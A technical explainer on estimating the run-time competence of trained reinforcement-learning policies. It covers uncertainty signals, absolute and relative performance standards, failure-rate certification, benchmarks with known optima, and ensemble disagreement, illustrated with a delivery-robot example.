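# Estimating the Competence of Reinforcement-Learning Policies at Run Time

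## What run-time competence means for a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program takes an action, which changes its environment, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have used this method to build game players stronger than any human, and engineers use it in industrial control. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the program observes to an action. Run-time competence concerns whether a trained policy, once in use, will do its job acceptably from the particular state it has reached.

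### The vocabulary, with a delivery robot

For example, a robot that carries packages across a campus might have to reach a certain office within 300 time steps. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) simulated such a robot in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, with crosswalks and doors between it and its goal. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the robot's position, the steps left, the traffic at the crosswalk, and which doors are open. The robot's sensors usually capture only part of the state. The *actions* are forward, left, right and wait. The *reward* is 1 on arrival before the deadline and 0 at every other step. A *rollout* is one whole run, from the post room until the delivery or the deadline.

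The *return* adds up the rewards from a given moment on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also gives it in recursive form:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

A *value function*, $V^\pi(s)$, gives the expected return from state *s* under policy π. In practice, another trained network, often called the critic, estimates it. With γ = 1, the robot's true value in any state equals its chance of delivering on time. With γ = 0.99, the value no longer equals that chance, because 0.37 could mean a certain delivery 100 steps from now or a 37% chance of delivering on the next step.

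The algorithm determines which of these networks exist after training. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a general reference for the field, treats value-based, policy-based and model-based methods separately. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a value function together, so anyone monitoring such a system can read both.

### Why there is always an action

A policy network with four possible actions computes a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. It usually does this with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 8, 2, 1 and 1 give the first action a probability above 0.99. The network produces probabilities for any input, including a robot's camera image of a building it never saw in training, and has no fifth output for "none of these". *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for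 Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) notes that a deployed agent will always select one action at each step.

A high probability also does not show that the action is a good one. A probability of 0.99 for "forward" means that the robot will go forward 99 times in 100 from that state. Training never required this probability to match the rate at which going forward succeeds.

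The probability can also be high for no good reason. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a very common type of network almost always produces confident classifications far from its training data. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of inputs into regions and the scores are linear functions of the input within each region. An input that moves far enough in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top score and the others generally grows with distance, and the softmax turns a growing gap into a probability close to 1. A high probability is therefore not reassuring on its own. The result does not imply overconfidence in any particular new corridor, however, because a camera's pixel values have limits and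 the robot cannot go arbitrarily far in this sense.

An ordinary policy network is not guaranteed to spread its probabilities evenly in unfamiliar states. *XQCfD* (2026), which fine-tunes policies that first learned from demonstrations, notes that a neural network's predictions outside its training data are undefined. The method needs even probabilities in unfamiliar states and gets them by changing the network's architecture.

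### Four questions that look like one

People who ask whether a policy "is confident" may be asking whether the current state resembles the training data (*familiarity*), whether the policy strongly prefers one action (*decisiveness*), whether the rollout will end well (*outcome*), or whether another policy could do better from here (*comparison*). The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answer to any of the others.

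| Pair | A case where one answer reassures and the other does not |
|---|---|
| Familiarity, decisiveness | At a junction from training, two corridors are equally short, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. |
| Familiarity, outcome | The robot is in a well-known corridor, 60 steps from the office, with 20 steps left. |
| Familiarity, comparison | The robot follows its usual route around a car park, while a simple route planner would save 80 steps. |
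| Decisiveness, outcome | The policy gives "forward" 0.99 in front of a door that someone has locked. |
| Decisiveness, comparison | The policy wavers between two exits, but both are as fast as any route can be. |
| Outcome, comparison | A fallen tree blocks the only path, so delivery fails under every policy. |

The last row matters most for anyone designing an alarm. A forecast of failure is a reason to warn the person waiting for the package, but it is a reason to switch controllers only if another would do better.

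Sequeira and colleagues' software measures several of these quantities separately. Its confidence measure is $1 - 2J$, where *J* is the entropy of the action probabilities (how evenly they are spread), scaled to run from 0 to 1. For the robot, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of about 0.76, and an even split between two corridors gives 0. The software has separate measures for the critic's value and for surprise, which is the gap between the critic's value one step earlier and what then followed. The split at the junction lowers confidence but need not change the other measures.

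Familiarity and decisiveness sometimes go together. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) used the entropy of a policy's action probabilities to detect states absent from training, and this was highly competitive with purpose-built detectors in its procedurally generated environments. Another team would have to check whether the result holds for its own policies and environments. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) does the reverse, using familiarity to estimate a policy's uncertainty. One of its measures treats the distance from the current state to the nearest state in a dataset as the uncertainty of the existing policy, so that a second, corrective policy acts only where the distance is large. At the familiar junction, this measure would be near zero even though the policy was evenly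 split between actions.

The question closest to competence is what outcome the policy will achieve. A critic estimates this, but its estimate can be badly wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Human amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game, and often collapsed only one move before the opponent captured a large group of stones. KataGo was strong on average, but that strength was a poor guide to its chance of winning from those positions against that opponent.

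In the second experiment, the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end. The critic did not help detect the error, since the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its output over 950 images. The policy and critic had also learned different errors. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. A critic trained alongside a policy is therefore a poor independent check on it, because the same coincidence in the training levels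 can mislead both.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the process. The robot may have used a crosswalk ten thousand times and still be unable to predict whether a line of cars will delay it by five steps or forty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. In the campus that Basich and colleagues simulated, the colour of a door indicates whether the robot may open it, but the colours' meanings change from building to building. The robot doesn't know what green means when it enters a new building, but some feedback there resolves this uncertainty.

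The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. More training helps with the doors, while the only help for the crosswalk is to leave earlier or go another way. Many signals are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, including disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same job. *Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets high disagreement among its value networks as a sign that either the state is unfamiliar or training never arrived at a stable action for it.

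Whether a robot's uncertainty can be removed depends on what the robot records. A follow-up paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), describes a robot that asks a person for permission to open doors. The person agrees half the time, apparently at random. Once the robot's description of the state includes the door's size, it turns out that the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one. Adding that feature removed all of the uncertainty, which more data without it could not have done.

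Neither kind of uncertainty is the same as a poor outlook. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* that an agent can be highly confident that a course of action will fail. A network trained to represent the randomness of the return may also do so inaccurately. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) tested networks that predict a whole distribution of returns. It used rollouts to find out which of two actions had the better worst-case returns. In the Atari game Breakout, one such network picked the safer action 81% of the time at states in the top strata, against 44% for a rule that looked only at average return. In Seaquest, at the states it marked as most critical, the same type of network picked the safer action only 24–34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

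### Rival definitions of competence

By the simplest definition, a policy is competent in a state if, starting from there, it will probably perform at least as well as a stated standard. Robotics researchers study nearly the same thing as *proficiency self-assessment*, which is closely related to work on machine self-confidence. Norton and colleagues define proficiency by four factors: how likely and how fully the robot will accomplish the task, within what time, under what variations in the environment, and relative to which standards. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, add that a claim of proficiency should state its span, meaning the goals, machines and environments it covers. For example, "The robot can deliver packages" may be true for one building in dry weather but not for the whole campus. They also distinguish failures caused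 by a wrong model of the world from failures caused by rewards that don't match what the robot's owner wants. The coin game adds a third source of failure, because the reward was correct and the agent still learned to head for the wrong place.

Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, turn the definition into a calculation. The standard is a time limit. The estimate of total time is the time already spent, plus the remaining time that the planner promises under normal conditions, multiplied by a correction factor η:

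$$\hat{C} = t + \bar{C}\cdot\eta$$

The factor comes from past runs with similar problems. Suppose the delivery robot has used 150 steps and its planner predicts 100 more. Past runs with 70% of the weight took 1.4 times as long as predicted, which gives a total of 290 steps and an on-time delivery. The other 30% took 1.8 times as long, which gives 330 steps and a late delivery. The estimated chance of success is therefore 0.7.

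To judge which past runs are similar, the method checks the assumptions built into the robot's software: that the camera image is clear, that the wheels turn at the expected speed, and that the map stays consistent. In a simulated navigation task, the rate of detected violations correlated strongly with completion time in all four mazes (r between 0.78 and 0.89). However, the researchers created the faults by degrading the camera and the wheels, which the checks were well placed to catch. A larger obstacle for trained policies is that a neural network's assumptions are implicit in its weights, whereas a designer can list those of a hand-built planner. This makes the checks harder to apply to reinforcement learning than the definition of competence.

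Basich and colleagues mean something else by competence. Their robot can cross a street at four levels of autonomy: a person does it, a person approves it first, a person supervises and can override, or nobody is involved. Its competence for an action in a state is the level with the lowest expected total cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person would respond:

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q\big(s,(a,l);\lambda_H\big)$$

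Here *l* is the level, *q* is the expected cost and $\lambda_H$ is the person's true pattern of approvals and overrides. In the simulation of a single repeated delivery, the robot asked for approval on 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150 it had stopped asking. It took 87.5% of its actions alone and left the rest to the person.

The autonomy definition treats competence as a property of the robot and its supervisor together. If a robot crosses a certain street safely 98 times in 100, its competence under the performance definition is 98% regardless of who supervises it, but under the autonomy definition its competence can change if the supervisor's time becomes more expensive, or if the supervisor underrates the robot and keeps overriding it. The performance definition is better for estimating competence while a policy runs, because anyone with a simulator can check the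 estimate by running the policy from the same state many times. The autonomy definition combines the estimate with a decision about who should act. That decision has to be made eventually, but errors are easier to trace when it is separate from the estimate.

### Before, during and after the task

An assessment made before departure draws on the task, the map, the first sensor readings and the record of earlier deliveries. It can determine whether to send the robot, but it can become outdated. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a search-and-rescue robot whose initial assessment is out of date once debris falls in its path.

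During the task, the estimator can also use the observations so far, the action probabilities and values at each step, the time spent, and any gap between what a model predicted and what happened. The outcome is still unknown, so every estimate at this stage is a forecast, and it must arrive early enough for somebody to act on it. Afterwards, the whole trajectory and its result are known. This is too late to help that delivery, but the estimator can learn from finished runs because they supply the correct answers. If a delivery took 260 steps, and at step 120 the planner had predicted 100 more, then the right correction factor at that moment was 140/100, or 1.4. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich also train a second model to evaluate the first one's assessments.

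To build a run-time estimate, an engineer first sets a standard, such as delivery within 300 steps in nine rollouts out of ten, because without one no outcome counts as a success or a failure. The engineer then chooses a signal, a number computed at every step that should fall when the robot is likely to fail, and tests it against real rollouts to see whether it does. The engineer needs those results to choose the threshold at which the signal raises an alarm, which involves a tradeoff between missed failures and needless stops. The last step is to arrange for a handover to a person or a simpler controller that can do better from the state in which the robot has stopped.

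## Choosing a standard of performance when the best policy is unknown

### The optimality gap

The natural standard for a policy is the best result that any policy could get from the same state. If $V^*(s)$ is that best expected return, the *optimality gap* of a policy π is

$$\text{Gap}^{\pi}(s) = V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)$$

For the delivery robot with γ = 1, both values are chances of delivering on time. If the best possible policy would succeed 90% of the time from the post room and the robot's policy succeeds 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2. If a fallen tree blocks the only path, both values and the gap are 0, even though the delivery will fail.

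Simulated rollouts give an estimate of $V^\pi(s)$, but $V^*(s)$ is much harder to get. Value iteration will find it if the engineer knows the probability of every transition, but Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that the method must search every combination of state and action until its estimates converge. Suppose the robot's campus has 1,000 positions and ten doors that can be open or shut, and the clock runs from 300 steps to zero. That makes about 307 million states and, with four actions, 1.2 billion combinations. A computer could manage this, but twenty more doors would multiply the number by about a million. A critic doesn't help, because it estimates $V^\pi$, which the engineer can already estimate from rollouts.

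### When an optimal policy scores badly

Israelsen and colleagues show why judging a policy by its return alone can be misleading when $V^*$ is unknown. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), lets a machine report on its own competence. Their running example is a simulated truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 on arrival. They set the standard at "break even", a total of zero, which the truck meets if it arrives within ten steps without being caught.

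On one typical map, the optimal policy, computed by value iteration, scored below break even over 10,000 simulations, and the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through. The low score reflects the difficulty of the map. (The policy was optimal for discounted reward, but the score was undiscounted, so a policy optimised for the score itself might do a little better.) Optimal policies on three other maps had no chance where capture was unavoidable, did poorly where few paths led to the goal, and did well where the truck had several escape routes.

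They also ran a bad policy, whose computation had stopped before converging, on the easiest of those maps. Every run ended below zero, which gives a score of −1 on FaMSeC's scale. This is the lowest possible score, and an optimal policy also gets it on a map where it always fails. Someone who sees only the −1 cannot tell whether to cancel the delivery or give the planner more computing time. An absolute standard shows whether the outcome will be acceptable, but a relative one is needed to find out whether a bad outcome is due to the policy.

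### Absolute standards: weighing good outcomes against bad

The simplest absolute standard is a minimum value, $V^\pi(s) \ge V_{\min}(s)$. Israelsen and colleagues object that someone would have to specify the minimum for every state, and that the value is an average, so it doesn't show how widely outcomes vary. The numbers are also partly arbitrary, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles its value. A fixed minimum of 500 might then become easy to meet.

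FaMSeC's *outcome assessment* works with the whole distribution of outcomes instead. The user picks an outcome measure *z*, such as total reward, and a threshold *z\** for the least acceptable result. The machine simulates its policy many times to estimate how likely each outcome is. It then computes the average excess above the threshold, *U*, and the average shortfall below it, *L*:

$$U = \int_{z^*}^{\infty} (z - z^*)\, f(z)\, dz, \qquad L = \int_{-\infty}^{z^*} (z^* - z)\, f(z)\, dz$$

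Here *f* is the probability density of the outcomes. The ratio *U*/*L* runs from zero to infinity, so a further formula converts it to a score between −1 and 1. In its simplest form this is

$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}$$

If a policy is equally likely to end at −5 or 25 and the threshold is 0, then *U* is 12.5, *L* is 2.5 and the score is 2/3. The odds of success are even, but the score is higher because the successes are further from the threshold than the failures.

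This weighting can also hide frequent failure. *U* − *L* is the average outcome minus the threshold, so the score is positive whenever the average is above the threshold. Consider a policy that finishes 1 point above the threshold in 90% of runs and 3 points below it in the rest, and another that finishes 1 point below in 90% of runs and 27 points above in the rest. Both have a ratio of 3 and a score of 0.5, but the first fails in 10% of runs and the second in 90%. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest other versions of the ratio to resolve it, including one that uses only the probabilities on each side of the threshold. That version suits tasks where the only outcomes are success and failure.

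Many outcomes are grades with no natural unit. For these, FaMSeC has a discrete ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_{z \ge z^*} (z - z^* + 1)\,P(z)}{\sum_{z < z^*} (z^* - z)\,P(z)}$$

For the delivery robot, the grades might be 0 for a lost package, 1 for a late delivery, 2 for an on-time delivery and 3 for an early one, with a threshold of 2. Suppose simulation gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Because of the "+ 1", an outcome at the threshold still counts in the policy's favour, so the numerator is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9. The denominator is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. The ratio is therefore 2.25, which the conversion above turns into a score of about 0.38.

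The result depends on how the user defines the grades. If the user inserts a grade for "delivered the next day" between lost and late, a lost package falls three grades below the threshold instead of two. The ratio drops to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 even if no package arrives the next day. Comparing two ratios therefore makes sense only if both use the same list of grades.

All these probabilities come from simulations before departure. The same calculation could use outcome forecasts made during a task, which a later section covers.

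### Certifying a failure rate

Some users need a guarantee more than a score. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance test for a policy that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. The customer can give the program observations and see its actions, but cannot inspect the network or its training.

An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not achieve the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. Counting both matters because a policy can avoid every safety violation by ending its episodes early, and another can finish every task by driving through hazards. The test then has to allow for luck. If *k* of *N* independent episodes fail, the true failure rate could be higher than *k*/*N*. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the failure rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with only a small probability δ:

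$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} p^j (1-p)^{N-j} = \delta$$

The policy passes if this bound is no higher than the allowed rate. With an allowed rate of 5% and 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), 45 episodes without a failure are enough, because a policy that fails 5% of the time has a probability of just under 0.1 of completing 45 episodes without failing. The requirement rises to 77 episodes with one failure, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. A policy whose failure rate is close to the limit needs far more episodes to pass.

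In their SafetyCar experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal within a safety budget of 100. GS and colleagues trained one policy with each of four algorithms: PPO and TRPO, two common methods, and "Lagrangian" versions of both that penalise safety costs during training. They ran 10,000 episodes for each policy in each test configuration, with an allowed failure rate of 0.05. Without added noise, all four policies failed the test:

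| Policy | Task not achieved | Safety budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% |
| TRPO | 0.00% | 19.70% | 19.70% | 20.63% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% | 14.49% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% |

PPO and TRPO would have passed a test of task completion alone with perfect scores. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy is a closer case, because its observed failure rate was under the limit and only its upper bound was over it. The bound is this high because GS and colleagues tested nine noise configurations and wanted 90% confidence in all nine verdicts at once, so each test had to meet a stricter level. If they had tested only this configuration, the bound would have been about 4.88% and the policy would have passed.

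The same policy did pass with random noise at an intensity of 0.05 added to the car's actions, with 4.44% observed failures and a bound of 4.93%. The difference from the result without noise is 16 failures in 10,000 episodes, which is too small to show that noise improves driving, and a separate batch run under the car's normal physics had 4.81% failures. With noise of the same intensity in the car's observations, the policy failed in 74% of episodes, an effect too large to attribute to chance.

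The meaning of a certificate depends on how failure is defined. Under small bounded disturbances, the average upper bound on the failure rate of the same TRPO-Lagrangian policy was 46% with a safety budget of 25, 22% with a budget of 50, and 2.3% with a budget of 250. GS and colleagues also tried to certify a minimum average reward, with much less success. The car averaged 23.35 without noise, but the certified minimum was −276.64, because the method uses no information about rewards except their range, and the allowed range was very wide. A failure rate is much easier to bound because it must lie between 0 and 1.

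These certificates cover a whole distribution of starting states, while a run-time estimate concerns the robot's current state. An engineer could apply the same arithmetic by copying that state into a simulator and running the policy from there 45 times. Repeating the check at all 300 steps of a delivery would raise the chance of at least one wrong verdict. To keep that chance at 10%, the robot would need 157 clean rollouts at each step. Any error in the simulator would also carry over to the result.

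### Relative standards: comparison with a trusted reference

A failure rate of 30% may be the best that any policy could achieve on a hard map. FaMSeC's *solver quality* measure therefore compares the policy with a reference policy, which is trusted but usually imperfect. A solver is any algorithm that takes a description of a task and produces a policy. The trusted solver that produces the reference policy can be slow and need a lot of computation, because it isn't used to control the truck.

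The first step is to simulate both policies on the same task many times and record the total reward of each run. Israelsen and colleagues considered comparing the policies state by state instead, but different solvers may cover different states. Comparing total rewards avoids this problem because any policy that can run in the simulator produces a distribution of them.

The next step measures how far apart the two distributions are, using the *Hellinger distance* *H*. For distributions *P* and *Q*, its square is

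$$H^2(P,Q) = 1 - \int \sqrt{P(r)\,Q(r)}\; dr$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ and the same standard deviation σ, the integral reduces to a short formula:

$$H^2 = 1 - e^{-(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

Suppose the reference policy averages 100 points, the candidate averages 120, and both have a standard deviation of 10. The exponent is −400/800 = −0.5, so $H^2$ = 1 − 0.607, or about 0.39, and *H* is about 0.63. If the standard deviations differ, a longer formula also accounts for the difference in spread.

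The distance would be the same if the candidate averaged 80, so the method makes it positive if the candidate's mean is higher than the reference's and negative if it is lower. A 20-point advantage is large if rewards range over 40 points but trivial if they range over 10,000, so the method also multiplies the distance by a scale factor. To get this factor, it divides the difference in means by the range of rewards seen across many tasks, then takes the square root. In the example, a range of 40 gives 0.71 × 0.63 = 0.44, while a range of 10,000 gives about 0.03. A final function maps the result onto a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two policies are equally good.

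To avoid running the trusted solver on every new task, Israelsen and colleagues ran it in advance on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained a *surrogate model* on the results. The surrogate consists of two neural networks that take features of a task and predict the mean and spread of the rewards the trusted solver would get. On a new map, the truck simulates only its own policy and compares the rewards with the surrogate's prediction.

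Two of these simplifications lose information. The Gaussian formula describes a distribution with one peak, but the truck's rewards on the map described earlier had two, one for deliveries and one for captures. The scale factor is also zero whenever the two means are equal, so a policy with highly variable rewards gets the same score as a steady one with the same average. Solver quality alone is therefore not enough for someone who cares about rare disasters.

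### What the solver-quality experiments found

All four experiments used Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that simulates possible futures from the current state. Its depth is the number of steps it looks ahead, and greater depth generally makes it better but slower.

On a road network with 13 intersections, the reference looked 9 steps ahead. Planners with depths of 6 to 10 scored about as well as the reference, and those with depths of 1 to 3 scored much worse. On a network with 45 intersections and a reference depth of 25, only depths of 22 and 28 came close. Depths of 7 and 10, which were in the range that worked on the small network, did very badly. Oddly, a depth of 1 scored 0.83, better than any depth from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a planner with moderate foresight detects the approaching gang and hesitates, which loses points at every step. These two experiments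 simulated the reference directly.

The other two experiments used the surrogate, with a depth-8 reference on the small network. One varied the probability that the truck goes where it steers. A depth-3 planner scored slightly better than the reference at a probability of 0.25 and slightly worse at 0.75. A depth-1 planner scored moderately worse than the reference at 0.25 and much worse at 0.75. The last experiment also varied a setting that controls how widely the planner explores. The depth-1 planner scored slightly better than the reference at one combination of settings and moderately worse at another.

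The results mostly follow the expected order, and they show that a planner's quality on one map poorly predicts its quality on another. None of them involves a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The calculation should also work for such policies, since it needs only simulated rewards, but the surrogate would have to predict a reference's performance on tasks much more complex than road networks.

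Some evidence suggests that people benefit from having both kinds of standard. Israelsen and colleagues summarise a study in which 255 online participants each decided whether to approve or cancel the truck's deliveries. Those who saw both the outcome assessment and the solver quality completed more deliveries on average than the other groups.

### When the reference is poor

No policy can beat the optimum, so the reference's value is at most $V^*$. It follows that

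$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \;\ge\; V^{\text{ref}}(s) - V^\pi(s)$$

If the reference makes 80% of its deliveries on time and the robot's policy makes 60%, the optimality gap is at least 0.2. Losing to any reference, even a mediocre one, proves that the policy can be improved. But if both make 60% of their deliveries on time, the gap could be anything from 0 to 0.4, so matching the reference doesn't show that the policy is close to optimal.

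A poor reference can make an incompetent policy look adequate. A solver-quality score above 1 gives some warning, because it cannot occur if the reference is optimal. A depth-3 planner scored slightly above its reference, which showed that the reference was not the best available under those conditions. But if the policy and the reference share a weakness, the score stays near 1 and gives no warning.

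An imperfect reference is less of a problem if it is also the fallback policy, the controller that would take over after an alarm. Comparing the current policy with it then shows whether a handover would help, and that decision doesn't depend on how far either policy is from optimal.

### Benchmarks built backwards from a known optimum

Measuring how good a reference is requires a task whose optimum is known. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) build such tasks by choosing a value function and then constructing an environment in which it is optimal. The learning algorithm trains in that environment as usual, without access to that value function.

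A one-dimensional example of their construction uses costs instead of rewards, so the gap is the policy's cost minus the optimal cost. Let *s* be a robot's distance from its target. The designer sets the lowest possible total cost from *s* to $2s^2$ and the cost of each step to $s^2 + 2a^2$, where *a* is the action, and has the action add to the position. The designer then uses their formula to find the missing part of the environment, which is how the robot's position changes when *a* = 0. One valid answer is that it doesn't change, so the next position is *s* + *a*.

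To check the result, one takes the cost of a step, adds the optimal cost from the next position and subtracts the optimal cost from the current one:

$$s^2 + 2a^2 + 2(s+a)^2 - 2s^2 = (s + 2a)^2$$

This quantity, the *Bellman residual*, is never negative, so no action can improve on the chosen value. It is zero when *a* = −*s*/2, so the optimal policy halves the distance at every step. Anyone can repeat this check without solving the task.

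Starting from *s* = 10, the optimal policy has a total cost of 200. A policy that jumps straight to the target has a total cost of 300, as does one that covers only a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. If an engineer used the slow policy as the reference for the fast one, solver quality would be exactly 1, even though both policies have a total cost 50% above the optimum. An absolute standard can also mislead here, because even the optimal policy would fail a limit of 150. On constructed tasks, an engineer can detect both errors and check whether a substitute score improves as the true gap shrinks. Later sections apply similar correlation tests to run-time signals.

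An algorithm that provides a good reference under one set of starting conditions may provide a poor one under another. Ouerdane and colleagues used their benchmarks to compare five learning algorithms on a simulated jointed arm and a vehicle with delayed controls. When the arm started from random positions, TD3 came closest to the optimum. When it started from a fixed position, PPO came closest by a large margin, and TD3 fell far short of it. On the vehicle, PPO was near the optimum and the other four algorithms were far from it.

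Training details can also affect how consistently a reference performs. Ouerdane and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which two versions of PPO differed only in the optimiser, the routine that updates the network's weights. Across 160 generated control problems, 80 for each version, one version's excess cost had about 2.6 times the variance of the other's. An engineer who tests a reference on only a few tasks could easily miss such a difference.

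The constructed tasks use equations chosen to make the proof work, and Ouerdane and colleagues warn that success on them does not show that a policy is ready for deployment. Testing a standard on these tasks can show that it is bad, but not that it will remain good on a real campus.

Even a known optimum can be an unfair standard if it relies on information that the policy lacks. Suppose the robot's policy makes 70% of its deliveries on time, the best policy using only the robot's sensors would make 75%, and a policy that knew which doors were locked would make 90%. Better training could close only 5 points of the 20-point gap between the robot's policy and the one that knows about the doors. Ouerdane and colleagues call the other 15 points an information penalty, and the robot would need better sensors to reduce it. For tasks with hidden information, they therefore base the optimum on what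 the learner can infer from its own observations and actions.

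## Training an ensemble and measuring its disagreement

Ensemble disagreement is a common run-time signal. The engineer trains several networks for the same job, gives all of them the current state, and measures how much their outputs differ.

### Why members agree in some states and differ in others

Each member of the ensemble starts with different random weights, so before training the members give different outputs in every state. Training moves these outputs towards the same targets, but only for states in the training data. In other states, some of the initial difference can remain.

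For very wide networks, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, derive a formula for the output after training. With a single training state $x_1$ and a fixed target *y*, it reduces to

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + c(x)\,\big[y - f_0(x_1)\big]$$

Here $f_0$ is the network before training, and *c*(*x*) is the change in the output at *x* per unit change in the output at $x_1$ during training. At $x_1$, *c* is 1, so every member outputs *y* after training. In a state that the network treats as unrelated to $x_1$, *c* is 0, so the output stays at its random starting value. If two members start at 0.4 and −0.5 in that state, they still differ by 0.9 after training.

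Real training sets have many states, and disagreement tends to shrink as the data becomes denser. In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues rely on an earlier result that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data.

The formula also shows how the method can fail. The value of *c* depends on the architecture, which the members usually share. Suppose the delivery robot meets a new kind of door that its networks treat almost exactly like an old one. Then *c* is close to 1, and each member's starting outputs for the two doors are nearly equal. Every member carries over its answer from the old door to the new one, so the members agree even if that answer is wrong.

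In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-member ensemble to fit a curve from three tight clusters of points. Between the clusters, the members agreed closely but their predictions were wrong.

Ensemble members fail in similar ways when they share inputs and training data. If the camera cannot show whether a door is locked, no member can detect it. In the coin game, five agents retrained from new random weights could easily all have run past a moved coin. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of competence than disagreement is of incompetence.

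### Building the ensemble

The simplest method is to train the same network several times, changing only the initial weights. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five networks this way. Other researchers have used between 3 and 35.

A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of disagreement. In Zanger and colleagues' wide-network theory, the members' outputs in a given state follow a normal distribution. The variance computed from *K* members then has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 100% for three members, 71% for five, 47% for ten and 24% for 35. A five-member ensemble can distinguish states whose true variances differ by a factor of ten much more reliably than states where they differ by a factor of two.

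Adding members to an ensemble takes more computing time and can also hurt the agent's performance. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* that adding members improved the detection of unfamiliar states, but their agents' reward stagnated or fell slightly.

*Bootstrapping* makes the members more diverse by training each one on a different random part of the data. Sedlmeier and colleagues used ten members. In one version, they used each recorded step to train a given member with probability 0.7. In another, the probability was 1, so all ten learned from the same data. To save computation, they built the members as ten output layers, or "heads", on top of shared hidden layers. The drawback is that if the shared layers discard a feature of the state, no head can recover it.

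A *randomized prior function* adds diversity in a different way. Each member *k* is the sum of a trainable network *f* and a random network *p* whose weights never change:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

*Q* is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, and β sets the strength of the prior. Suppose the correct value is 0.8, β is 1, and two members' priors output 0.3 and −0.2. Training makes their trainable parts output 0.5 and 1.0, so each member's two parts add up to 0.8. In an unfamiliar state, the trainable parts have not learned to offset the priors, so the members' sums usually differ.

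How well this works depends on the prior, which is usually a small random network of the same type as the trainable one. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that such priors were nearly straight lines over their test range, so fitting them at the clusters also cancelled them in between. They instead used sums of random cosine waves as priors. The engineer can set the typical wavelength, and a short one lets the prior vary between the training points.

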